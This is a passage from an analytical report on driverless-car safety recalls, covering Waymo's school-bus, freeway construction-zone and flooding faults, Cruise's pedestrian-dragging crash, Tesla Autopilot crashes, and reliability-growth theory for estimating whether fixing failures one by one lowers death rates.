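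By then Waymo's engineers were analysing an increase in such events, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. It made the vehicles prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

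The recall came later and changed nothing in the cars. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and the company filed it on 10 December.

### Violations during and after the update

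Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). This makes its count the best public record of the problem. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the school year began, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

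Five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo had written to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. But the rollout only began on 5 November, and Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reports that the district's 19 clips date from 19 August to 14 November. If those dates are right, all five violations happened before the rollout ended, and the cars involved may still have had the old software.

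The later violations are much better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported one on 1 December, which the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, took as proof that the changes had not solved the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more violations followed on 12 and 14 January. The district's total by then was 24 according to Ekbatani and 23 according to Blad. In Atlanta, the total since May 2025 rose from six in December (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) to nine by late January.

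Austin therefore had four or five violations in the eight weeks after the rollout. Schools closed for Thanksgiving week and about two weeks at Christmas, leaving roughly five school weeks, so the rate was 0.8 to 1.0 violations per school week, compared with 1.5 before the rollout. Assuming five violations, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 80 per cent to a rise of about 75 per cent, so the update could have prevented most violations or none. It almost certainly didn't prevent 90 per cent of them, because we would then expect fewer than one violation in five school weeks, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 800.

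In early December, the district also tried to help Waymo find the problem by providing a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani there were "another two or three violations" after the tests.

### The request to stop during school hours

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The letter set no geographical limit, although many news reports described it as a request to stay away from schools. Buses also pick up children far from school, so a ban on driving near schools would not have covered many of the stops.

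This interim remedy would have been unusually reliable because the district knows when its buses run, but it would also have closed the Austin service for more than eight hours each school day. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes Sneed telling reporters that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment".

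At the rate seen after the update, closing the service at those hours would have prevented about one violation a week in Austin. Whether that justified the closure depends mostly on how dangerous each violation was.

### A remote assistant gives the wrong answer

The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m., with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop.

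Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

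Here the software stopped the car correctly and requested help, but the human assistant who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty made the error. Changing the rule about blocking priority vehicles could not prevent this. Possible fixes include giving assistants better video, requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or keeping the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. The last fix depends on reliable sensors, and it might not have worked here, given the software's uncertainty.

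The event also shows a weakness in using remote assistance as a fallback for rare situations. The assistant faced no emergency and could have kept the car stopped while looking again, but one wrong word sent it past children boarding a bus. Training and a better interface can reduce such errors, but a software update can't remove them from every assistant at once.

### Two federal investigations

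On 23 January 2026, the NTSB opened its investigation into the 12 January event and similar ones involving Austin's school buses. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March, and it was still investigating in November. It cannot order a recall, but it intends to recommend ways to prevent such events.

NHTSA, which does have that power, replaced its original investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that these are nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns.

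Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the document in which the agency opened its query. NHTSA writes that "a majority" of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the update. The agency keeps the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential, and the only public number is eight traffic citations from Austin. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

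Whether a majority of violations after the update means that it failed depends on the period NHTSA counted. If the count ended in mid-January 2026, it included only about five school weeks after the update, compared with nine between the release's wide deployment and the end of the rollout, so a majority would mean that violations had become more frequent. If the count ran until November 2026, it would include about 35 school weeks after the update, when the fleet was also driving more miles each week. The cars would then have driven about six times as far in term time as in the nine weeks before, so even an update that prevented 80 per cent of violations per mile would leave slightly more of them after 17 November than before.

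Austin's public count shows the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before the rollout ended and four or five in the two months after. The majority must therefore come from later months, other cities, or incidents that Waymo found in its own records.

Waymo's main reply to the query is that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. If nearly all the incidents after the November update happened before then, they fell within about 12 school weeks. Since they make up a majority of all the incidents, the weekly rate in that period can't have been much lower than in the nine weeks before the update. That would mean the November update did little and a later change by Waymo produced most of the improvement. However, incidents that led to no citation could have continued after March, which would weaken this inference.

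The period without citations is encouraging in itself because it includes at least 20 school weeks. If Austin's cameras and police caught violations as reliably as before, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025.

### Why did violations continue?

The update probably removed one cause of several. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled fault, all from before the update's rollout ended, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Some of the other violations may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. But Waymo says its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the August release. Atlanta's count begins in May, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's begins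 with the first week of classes in August, which was about a month before most cars had that release.

Some violations also don't match the fault in the recall, which caused a car to slow or stop for a bus and then continue too early. Hafezizadeh said some cars didn't stop at all before passing. WSMV describes a video from December in which a Waymo passed the bus before stopping briefly. These cars may have failed to recognise the signals. Waymo seems to have considered that possibility, since it used the tests with the district to collect data on different light patterns.

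Remote assistance was another cause, but investigators have published its role only for the 12 January event. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain when the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, and to provide video of any remote assistance during each incident. Those records should show whether the January mistake was unusual.

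Fleet growth can explain a larger number of violations, but not why any occurred after the update. If the update had reduced λ to zero, driving more miles would not have produced any more violations. Waymo had 3,067 of the affected driving systems in November 2025 and listed 3,871 fifth-generation systems in a separate recall in May 2026. Weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026. This growth was also too slow to explain what happened in Austin within two months of the rollout.

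Better detection is unlikely to explain the Austin violations either, because the district had put cameras on every bus more than a year before the update. But it could have raised NHTSA's national count, because schools elsewhere had more reason to look for Waymos in their videos once the problem was in the news, and the agency's investigation required Waymo to search its own records. Extra reports from these sources could hide a fall in actual violations.

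Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus whose signals are on would best distinguish between these explanations, because violations per mile also depend on how many buses the cars meet.

| Explanation | Violations per encounter after the update | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The update removed one cause of several | Lower, but above zero | Later violations in which the software had not calculated that the car was in the way |
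| Remote assistants made mistakes | Above zero, mostly in encounters where the car asked for help | Wrong answers shortly before the cars moved |
| The fleet met more buses | Unchanged, if growth is the whole explanation | Violations increasing in proportion to encounters |
| More cameras recorded violations | Higher only where recording improved | No increase in districts with unchanged cameras |

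NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 5,000 encounters with stopped buses a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks amount to about one per 3,000 encounters. Showing a tenfold improvement with 95 per cent confidence would then take 90,000 encounters without a violation, or 18 school weeks. Waymo's cars may well have had that many since March, so the company probably has enough data to tell whether the problem is now under control.

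### The comparison with human drivers

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Human drivers set a low standard, since a national association of school transport directors estimates that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, Blad reports. Americans drive 3.32 trillion miles a year, so that is about one violation per 79,000 miles.

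But the estimate comes from surveys, while Austin's cameras record human drivers and Waymos in the same way. They record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers. If Austin's roughly one million residents drive as much as the average American, that is about one violation per 1.4 million miles. Waymo's 1.5 violations a week would add up to 54 over a 36-week school year. If a quarter of the fleet's 2 million weekly miles were in Austin, an assumption generous to Waymo, its cars would have had one violation per 480,000 miles.

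On these rough figures, Waymo's cars committed about a sixth as many violations per mile as the national estimate for human drivers, but about three times as many as human drivers in Austin. The Austin comparison is fairer, but human drivers do much of their driving on freeways, where school buses don't stop. If half of Austin's miles were on such roads, the human rate on the rest would be one violation per 700,000 miles. Waymo's rate would still have been somewhat higher than that in autumn 2025, and about the same in the two months after the update. The Austin figures did not support Peña's claim in January, but the record since March may now support it.

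In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects to the comparison for another reason, arguing that Waymo's wording suggests more than the company claims about its performance around school buses. He also criticises the company for continuing to expose children to an avoidable danger after "at least two failed attempts" at a fix. A low average rate doesn't refute that criticism, because Waymo knew about the fault and could have stopped driving during the hours when it occurred.

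### How dangerous were the violations?

Waymo emphasises that none of the violations led to a collision, and says in the recall filing that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. A car that wrongly drove on could therefore still brake for a child. This is a good reason to expect a low q, but braking does not always prevent a collision. The Waymo in Santa Monica braked and still hit a child at under 6 mph, although Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

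The lack of collisions is weak statistical evidence. Austin and Atlanta had recorded about 33 violations by late January 2026, none of which involved a collision. By the rule of three, this shows only that the chance of a collision is probably below 9 per cent per violation. If one violation in 1,000 killed somebody, the fault would cause about 0.08 deaths per 100 million miles at the autumn 2025 rate of violations, or 8 per cent of the national death rate.

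Data on human drivers put a much tighter limit on q, the share of illegal passes that are fatal. If q were one in 1,000, the estimated 42 million illegal passes a year would kill 42,000 people, more than died in all American road crashes in 2025. Even if the survey estimate were ten times too high, these passes would cause more than a tenth of all road deaths, which is implausible for a danger confined mostly to school hours. So q for human drivers must be far below one in 1,000. Unless Waymo's cars are much more dangerous than human drivers when they pass a bus, this fault accounts for a very small part of the deaths the cars are expected to cause, even at the rate of illegal passes before the update.

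## How have other software fixes and recalls fared?

Several fixes may have worked, but one of the largest did not. In June 2026 Waymo updated its freeway-capable cars to keep them out of construction zones, and that autumn its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 more times. Most other recalls of driverless cars have had no reported repeat of the problem. However, many of the fleets were so small, or stopped operating so soon, that a repeat was unlikely even if the fix did nothing.

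### The recall record

The table lists 14 recalls that companies filed between April 2023 and November 2026, in order of filing. "None reported" means no known public report describes the same fault after the remedy. That is a weaker finding than "shown fixed", which would require the cars to have encountered the trigger many times while someone checked the results. None of these fixes meets that standard on the public evidence.

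| Company and fault | Vehicles | First known event | Time until the fleet had the remedy | Type of remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: misjudged an articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 2 days | Patch | None reported |
| Cruise: pulled over after hitting a pedestrian | 950 | 2 October 2023 | 24 days to a full stop | Full stop, then a patch for supervised cars | None reported, but driverless service never resumed |
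| Cruise: braked unexpectedly | 1,194 | By December 2022 | About 17 months | Patch | None reported, in supervised driving |
| Zoox: braked hard near motorcyclists and cyclists | 258 | Spring 2024 | About 6 months | Patch | None reported |
| Zoox: misjudged a car approaching from the side | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 9 days | Patch | None reported |
| Waymo: hit gates and chains | 1,212 | By May 2024 | About 6 months | Patch | None reported |
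| Zoox: could move off beside a person lying down | 270 | 8 May 2025 | 13 days | Patch | None reported |
| Waymo: passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 8 weeks | Patch | Yes |
| Zoox: crossed lane lines at junctions | 332 | 26 August 2025 | 115 days | Two patches | First patch was partial; none reported after the second |
| Waymo: drove into flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Restriction, with a final remedy to follow | Disputed |
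| Waymo: entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 79 days | Restrictions, then a patch | Yes |
| Zoox: drove into heavy smoke | 105 | 20 June 2026 | 25 days | Restriction, then a patch | None reported |
| Waymo: entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No final remedy by late November | Patch, then no freeway driving | Yes, after the patch |
| Waymo: did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Before 6 November 2026 | Finished 6 November | Patch | None reported |

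The quickest patch followed a Cruise taxi's crash into an articulated bus. Cruise updated every affected car within two days and determined that the scenario "would not recur", according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). This may well be true of the same bus making the same movement, but Cruise's driverless cars were on the road for only seven more months, so they had little time to encounter other articulated vehicles.

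Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also patches quickly. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) describes a collision between an empty Zoox and a passenger car on 8 April 2025. The corrected software was in use by 17 April. Zoox's small fleet makes it hard to tell whether such patches work. In June 2026 an empty Zoox drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that had no cones around it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) lists 105 vehicles and a software fix on 15 July. If those cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, about as much as a Waymo, they would have covered roughly 2 million miles between the fix and early December. If the fault did not recur over that distance, the rule of three would show only that it occurs less than once per 700,000 miles.

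One recall can also cover several failure modes that look alike from outside. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near junctions between August and December 2025. Zoox traced them to multiple causes, including double-parked vehicles that the software mislabelled, unexpected route changes, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November addressed some of these causes. Zoox kept counting the crossings, found that more work was needed and released a second update on 19 December. If it had stopped counting after the first update, it could have mistaken a partial fix for a complete one.

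The date of a recall is a poor guide to how quickly the fault was repaired. Waymo recalled software from before 7 November 2024 because its cars hit gates and chains at low speed, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is dated 12 May 2025. NHTSA investigated the case, reviewed 367 reports, 109 of them crashes, and closed the investigation without further action, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Companies may have made many other repairs without a recall, and outsiders can't count how many of those faults came back.

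### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

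These measures did not prevent a larger incident on 18 May, when seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple riding in a Waymo that month when it accelerated through a construction zone while police chased it.

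Waymo filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, the day after it began installing new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June.

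*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Then, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

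California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that three cars had entered a construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall concerning closed freeway lanes, before it had finished the remedy. This recall covers 4,488 vehicles, more than the June recall, because it includes Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as its fifth.

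The counts show no sign of a large improvement. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Both periods begin and end close to known events, which inflates the rates. A fair comparison would also need the freeway miles driven in each period. Waymo's cars may have had no entries from late June to the end of September, or the November recall's count may start only in October.

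The entries also came in groups, which a rate per mile doesn't show. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so workers there may face several cars in quick succession. Waymo's first recall, in 2024, followed a similar case, when two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. If an operator notices one car entering a closed lane, it can reroute the others long before engineers finish a patch.

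None of the 24 entries caused a reported collision. If the entries were independent, the chance of a collision would probably be below 12 per cent per entry, but they were not, so the evidence is weaker. Even if collisions are rare, q could be high, because a car travelling at freeway speed among people on foot is likely to kill anyone it hits.

Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and there was then a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

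Other companies have also had trouble with cars losing track of people close to them. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a car that could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Cruise's car lost track of the pedestrian beneath it. One company's patch does not fix another's software, but each company could test for the same mistake after reading a competitor's recall.

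### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. On faster roads the software could slow for such water without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

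The affected systems date from as early as 17 March 2022, so the fault may have been latent for up to four years. By the time it appeared, Waymo had driven roughly 230 million rider-only miles in the five areas for which it publishes mileage. One event over that distance suggests a λ of about one per 230 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from one per 41 million to one per 9 billion. The true rate depends heavily on weather and place. A fleet that drives mostly in Arizona and California will encounter few flooded roads with fast traffic, but after expansion into stormier cities a very rare fault can recur each storm season.

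The developers had evidently considered floods, since the software could detect them, but the car responded wrongly after detecting one. It would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors could detect standing water. A simulated drive that continued to the water's edge might have revealed the fault years earlier.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the event, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is about as quick as an interim remedy can be, and k (the number of occurrences before recognition) was apparently one. Four days later, Waymo decided on a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA did not accept the restriction as the final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy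 and required an amended report describing one.

The restriction works only if Waymo can predict where water will collect. A flash flood can cover a road before a forecast or map shows it, and a blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman says that Waymo's quick fixes for school buses, construction zones and floods all led to further incidents. He gives dates that support this for construction zones but none for floods, and Waymo's recall report lists only the San Antonio event, so it is less clear that the flood restriction failed.

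Koopman also argues that Waymo should have investigated and considered standing down after the first construction-zone event on 11 April, without waiting for five more. The flood case shows that the company can act on a single event. It may have judged a flooded road to be more dangerous than a missed closure sign, or taken longer to notice the missed sign. Acting on 11 April would have reduced k in the earlier formula from six to one.

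### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car's collision detection software, which chose how to respond after a crash, wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side. The software pulled the car out of traffic after many collisions, so after stopping, the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

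Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often this could happen. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). At Waymo's mid-2026 mileage, that would be once every 2.5 to 25 weeks. The range is wide, but this is a rare public example of a company estimating how often a failure could recur after it had happened once.

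By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company paused its driverless fleet nationwide on 26 October, citing the estimate, the state's decision and the need to rebuild trust. In November it filed a recall for 950 systems. The software update would have kept the car still in the October crash. Cruise installed it on the supervised test cars still operating and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they returned.

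NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise on 14 January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its systems were running on public roads. The investigation gathered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries.

The fix may have worked, but no fleet drove far enough to show it. By the rule of three, ruling out the rates in Cruise's estimate would take 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat. Supervised cars also can't test this well, because the safety driver would normally take over after the car hit somebody. Replaying the October crash shows that the car would have stayed still, but not whether the new software would respond correctly after crashes with different angles, speeds and victims. Staying still can also hurt someone, as it did when a Waymo stopped on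 a teenager's foot.

### Tesla's driver assistance and crossing trucks

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, has a longer record than any driverless fleet, and it includes two very similar fatal crashes. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot crashed the same way in Delray Beach, Florida, also killing its driver.

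Between the two crashes, in September 2016, Tesla released a software update that relied more on radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the update would probably have prevented the Williston death. The Delray Beach car had different hardware and software, so its crash did not directly test that update. But another person had died in the same situation, almost three years after Tesla learned of it. Tesla told the NTSB that its system was not designed to detect crossing traffic reliably.

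After the first death, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for. If Tesla had limited Autopilot to freeways, drivers could not have used it on either road, since both had junctions where trucks could cross. The Delray Beach driver turned Autopilot on about ten seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight. An inattentive driver could have crashed without Autopilot, but might have kept watching the road if he had been steering.

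Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to keep drivers attentive. The update added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers who used Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, and it could suspend the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By then, NHTSA had linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. The update relied on drivers to catch whatever the software missed and did not enable the car to recognise a trailer across the road. Driverless operators could not use such a remedy because their cars have no human driver to monitor the software.

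When NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, it objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could readily reverse it. The 20 or more crashes in updated cars show that the danger remained, but we can't tell whether it fell without knowing the miles driven on Autopilot. NHTSA had not published a conclusion by late 2025.

### Restricting service or patching the software

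Any restriction takes effect immediately, but some require much more prediction than others. Cruise's full stop required none. A ban on freeway driving requires only a map of the freeways and a car that follows its route, although a routing error once put a Waymo on a freeway. Waymo's flood restriction depends on forecasts, and its first response to the Phoenix events depended on knowing which roads were closed. Koopman draws a similar lesson from Waymo's quick fixes and warns companies not to assume that they can track every hazard in real time.

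Broader restrictions are more reliable but cut more service, and they can also reduce safety. If Waymo's passengers take human-driven cars instead, they lose any safety advantage Waymo has on those trips. If freeways account for 1 million of the fleet's weekly miles, and human drivers take over all of them at the national death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, that adds 0.011 expected deaths a week. In October and early November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes about 1.9 times a week. At that rate, the freeway ban prevents more deaths than it causes if these entries would kill more than about one person per 175 entries on average.

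This calculation is generous to Waymo because it assumes that the cars would cause no other deaths on freeways, that every passenger would switch to a human driver for the same distance, and that human drivers are as dangerous on freeways as elsewhere. Freeways have fewer deaths per mile than most roads. With more realistic figures, the ban would be worthwhile at a lower q. Nobody has measured q for these entries, and 24 entries without a collision are too few to distinguish one death in 100 entries from one in 1,000. The case for the ban therefore depends on a judgement about how likely a car is to hit workers in a closed lane.

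A patch keeps the service running, but it has to work in situations that the engineers have not seen. Waymo's June update had to handle ramp signs, rows of cones and anything else a road crew might put out. Koopman asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions, has made such fixes harder. Engineers can't fix such a network by correcting a line of code, and retraining it to handle cones may change how it behaves in other situations. Koopman's question can't be answered from the recall reports. Similar problems can arise without a neural network, as when Waymo's rule for making way for priority vehicles sent its cars past school buses.

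Keeping cars off freeways also prevents Waymo from gathering driverless evidence about whether a freeway patch works. In June Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. Based on the rate of entries in October and November, Waymo would need about 109 days of ordinary freeway service without an entry to show a tenfold reduction with 95 per cent confidence, and longer to account for entries that come in groups. Before its cars return, Waymo must now show the California DMV that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo will have to gather most of that evidence from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving. Unlike the Cruise test cars, supervised Waymos could test the response to construction zones fairly directly, because a safety driver can let the car approach a row of cones and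 take over only if it starts to drive through.

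## Does fixing failures one by one bring the death rate down?

Repairing failures one at a time soon removes the common failure modes but has little effect on the rarest, because engineers can't repair a mode that nobody has seen. The system in the earlier example has ten common modes and 500 rare ones. If engineers perfectly repaired each mode the first time it occurred, then after 271 million miles (Waymo's rider-only total to June 2026) they would have eliminated all ten common modes but only about 13 of the rare ones. Deaths would fall from 1.0 to 0.49 per 100 million miles. Ten more years of driving at the mid-2026 pace would lower the rate only to about 0.40.

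This calculation is based on reliability growth theory, which engineers have used since at least the 1970s to predict how often a program will fail as its developers find and remove faults. A fault is a software defect, and corresponds roughly to a failure mode. The simplest models assume that developers correctly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, that removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures, and that people keep using the software in the same way.

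### What old failure modes can still contribute

If a failure mode occurs λ times per mile and its first occurrence leads to a perfect repair, the chance that it remains after T miles is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λT). The table shows this contribution after 271 million miles.

| Occurrence rate | Chance that the mode is still there | Expected failures per billion miles at that point |
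|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Once per 100 million miles | 7% | 0.7 |
| Once per 271 million miles | 37% | 1.4 |
| Once per billion miles | 76% | 0.8 |
| Once per 10 billion miles | 97% | 0.1 |

Common failure modes contribute little because engineers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare ones contribute little because they seldom happen. The average contribution of a mode with rate λ is λe^(−λT), whose derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT). The derivative is zero at λ = 1/T, where the average contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), with e about 2.718.

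Adding up this maximum for N modes gives an upper bound of N/(eT) on the expected failure rate, as Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* in 1996. For 500 modes and 271 million miles, the bound is 500 ÷ (2.718 × 271 million), or 0.68 failures per million miles. The corresponding bound on deaths would be 0.034 per 100 million miles if one failure in 2,000 killed somebody, and 6.8, about six times the national rate, if one in ten did.

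The bound requires an estimate of N, the number of faults, which nobody knows for a driverless car. For some of their examples, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50 per cent more faults than developers had already found. That would be hard to justify for a system that may have many rare faults nobody has seen. Koopman's hypothetical system, for example, has 100,000 possible surprises and starts with one surprise per million miles. After 271 million miles, the bound is 136 per million miles, and it wouldn't fall below the starting rate until the system had driven 37 billion miles.

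### Why real software usually does better than the bound

The bound is pessimistic because a system can reach it only if every one of its failure modes occurs at a rate of 1/T. As the fleet drives further, T grows and this worst-case rate falls, but the modes' actual rates stay the same. The 500 rare modes in the worked example cause about 0.05 failures per million miles, a fourteenth of the bound.

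Bishop and Bloomfield calculated how far the failure rate is below the bound when modes have widely different rates. If each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of modes, the failure rate is about N/(2.3RT), where R is the number of bands. For 500 modes over five bands, that gives 0.16 failures per million miles after 271 million miles, a factor of 4.2 below the bound. This even spread corresponds to an exponent a of 1 in the earlier power law.

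When the exponent a is between 1 and 2 and the spread of rates is wide enough, the failure rate falls in proportion to T^(a−2), where T is the amount of driving. If a is 1.5, ten times as much driving cuts the failure rate by about two thirds. The closer a is to 2, the less the same increase in driving reduces the rate.

Tests on real programs broadly supported the theory. In one experiment on three programs with 31 faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum. One was far shorter because an earlier correction had introduced a new fault, but this had little effect on later reliability. Records from the Tropico-R telephone exchange were less regular. The exchange's reliability was sometimes more than ten times the minimum during early testing but dropped later, apparently when new sites with different configurations triggered new faults.

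A driverless fleet that expands to new cities could show the same pattern. Suppose 50 of its 500 failure modes occur only on snowy roads, and none of its first 271 million miles were in snow. Those miles provide no evidence about the 50 modes. After 4 million miles in snow, the bound on their combined rate on snowy roads is still 4.6 failures per million miles. Total distance is thus a poor value for T when most of the driving has been in Arizona and California.

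If engineers can measure the initial failure rate, they can tighten the bound. For Tropico-R, Bishop and Bloomfield started from a measured rate of about one failure a day and predicted later rates of around one a year to within a factor of three. An operator of driverless cars can measure its initial rate of common failures well, but it doesn't know its initial rate of rare fatal ones.

### Repairs that fail or add new modes

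If each repair works only with probability p, repairs remove the mode at an average rate of pλ per mile instead of λ. The expected contribution becomes λe^(−pλT), and the bound rises to N/(epT). Bishop and Bloomfield give the equivalent formula for faults that take several failures to diagnose, with the number of failures in place of 1/p.

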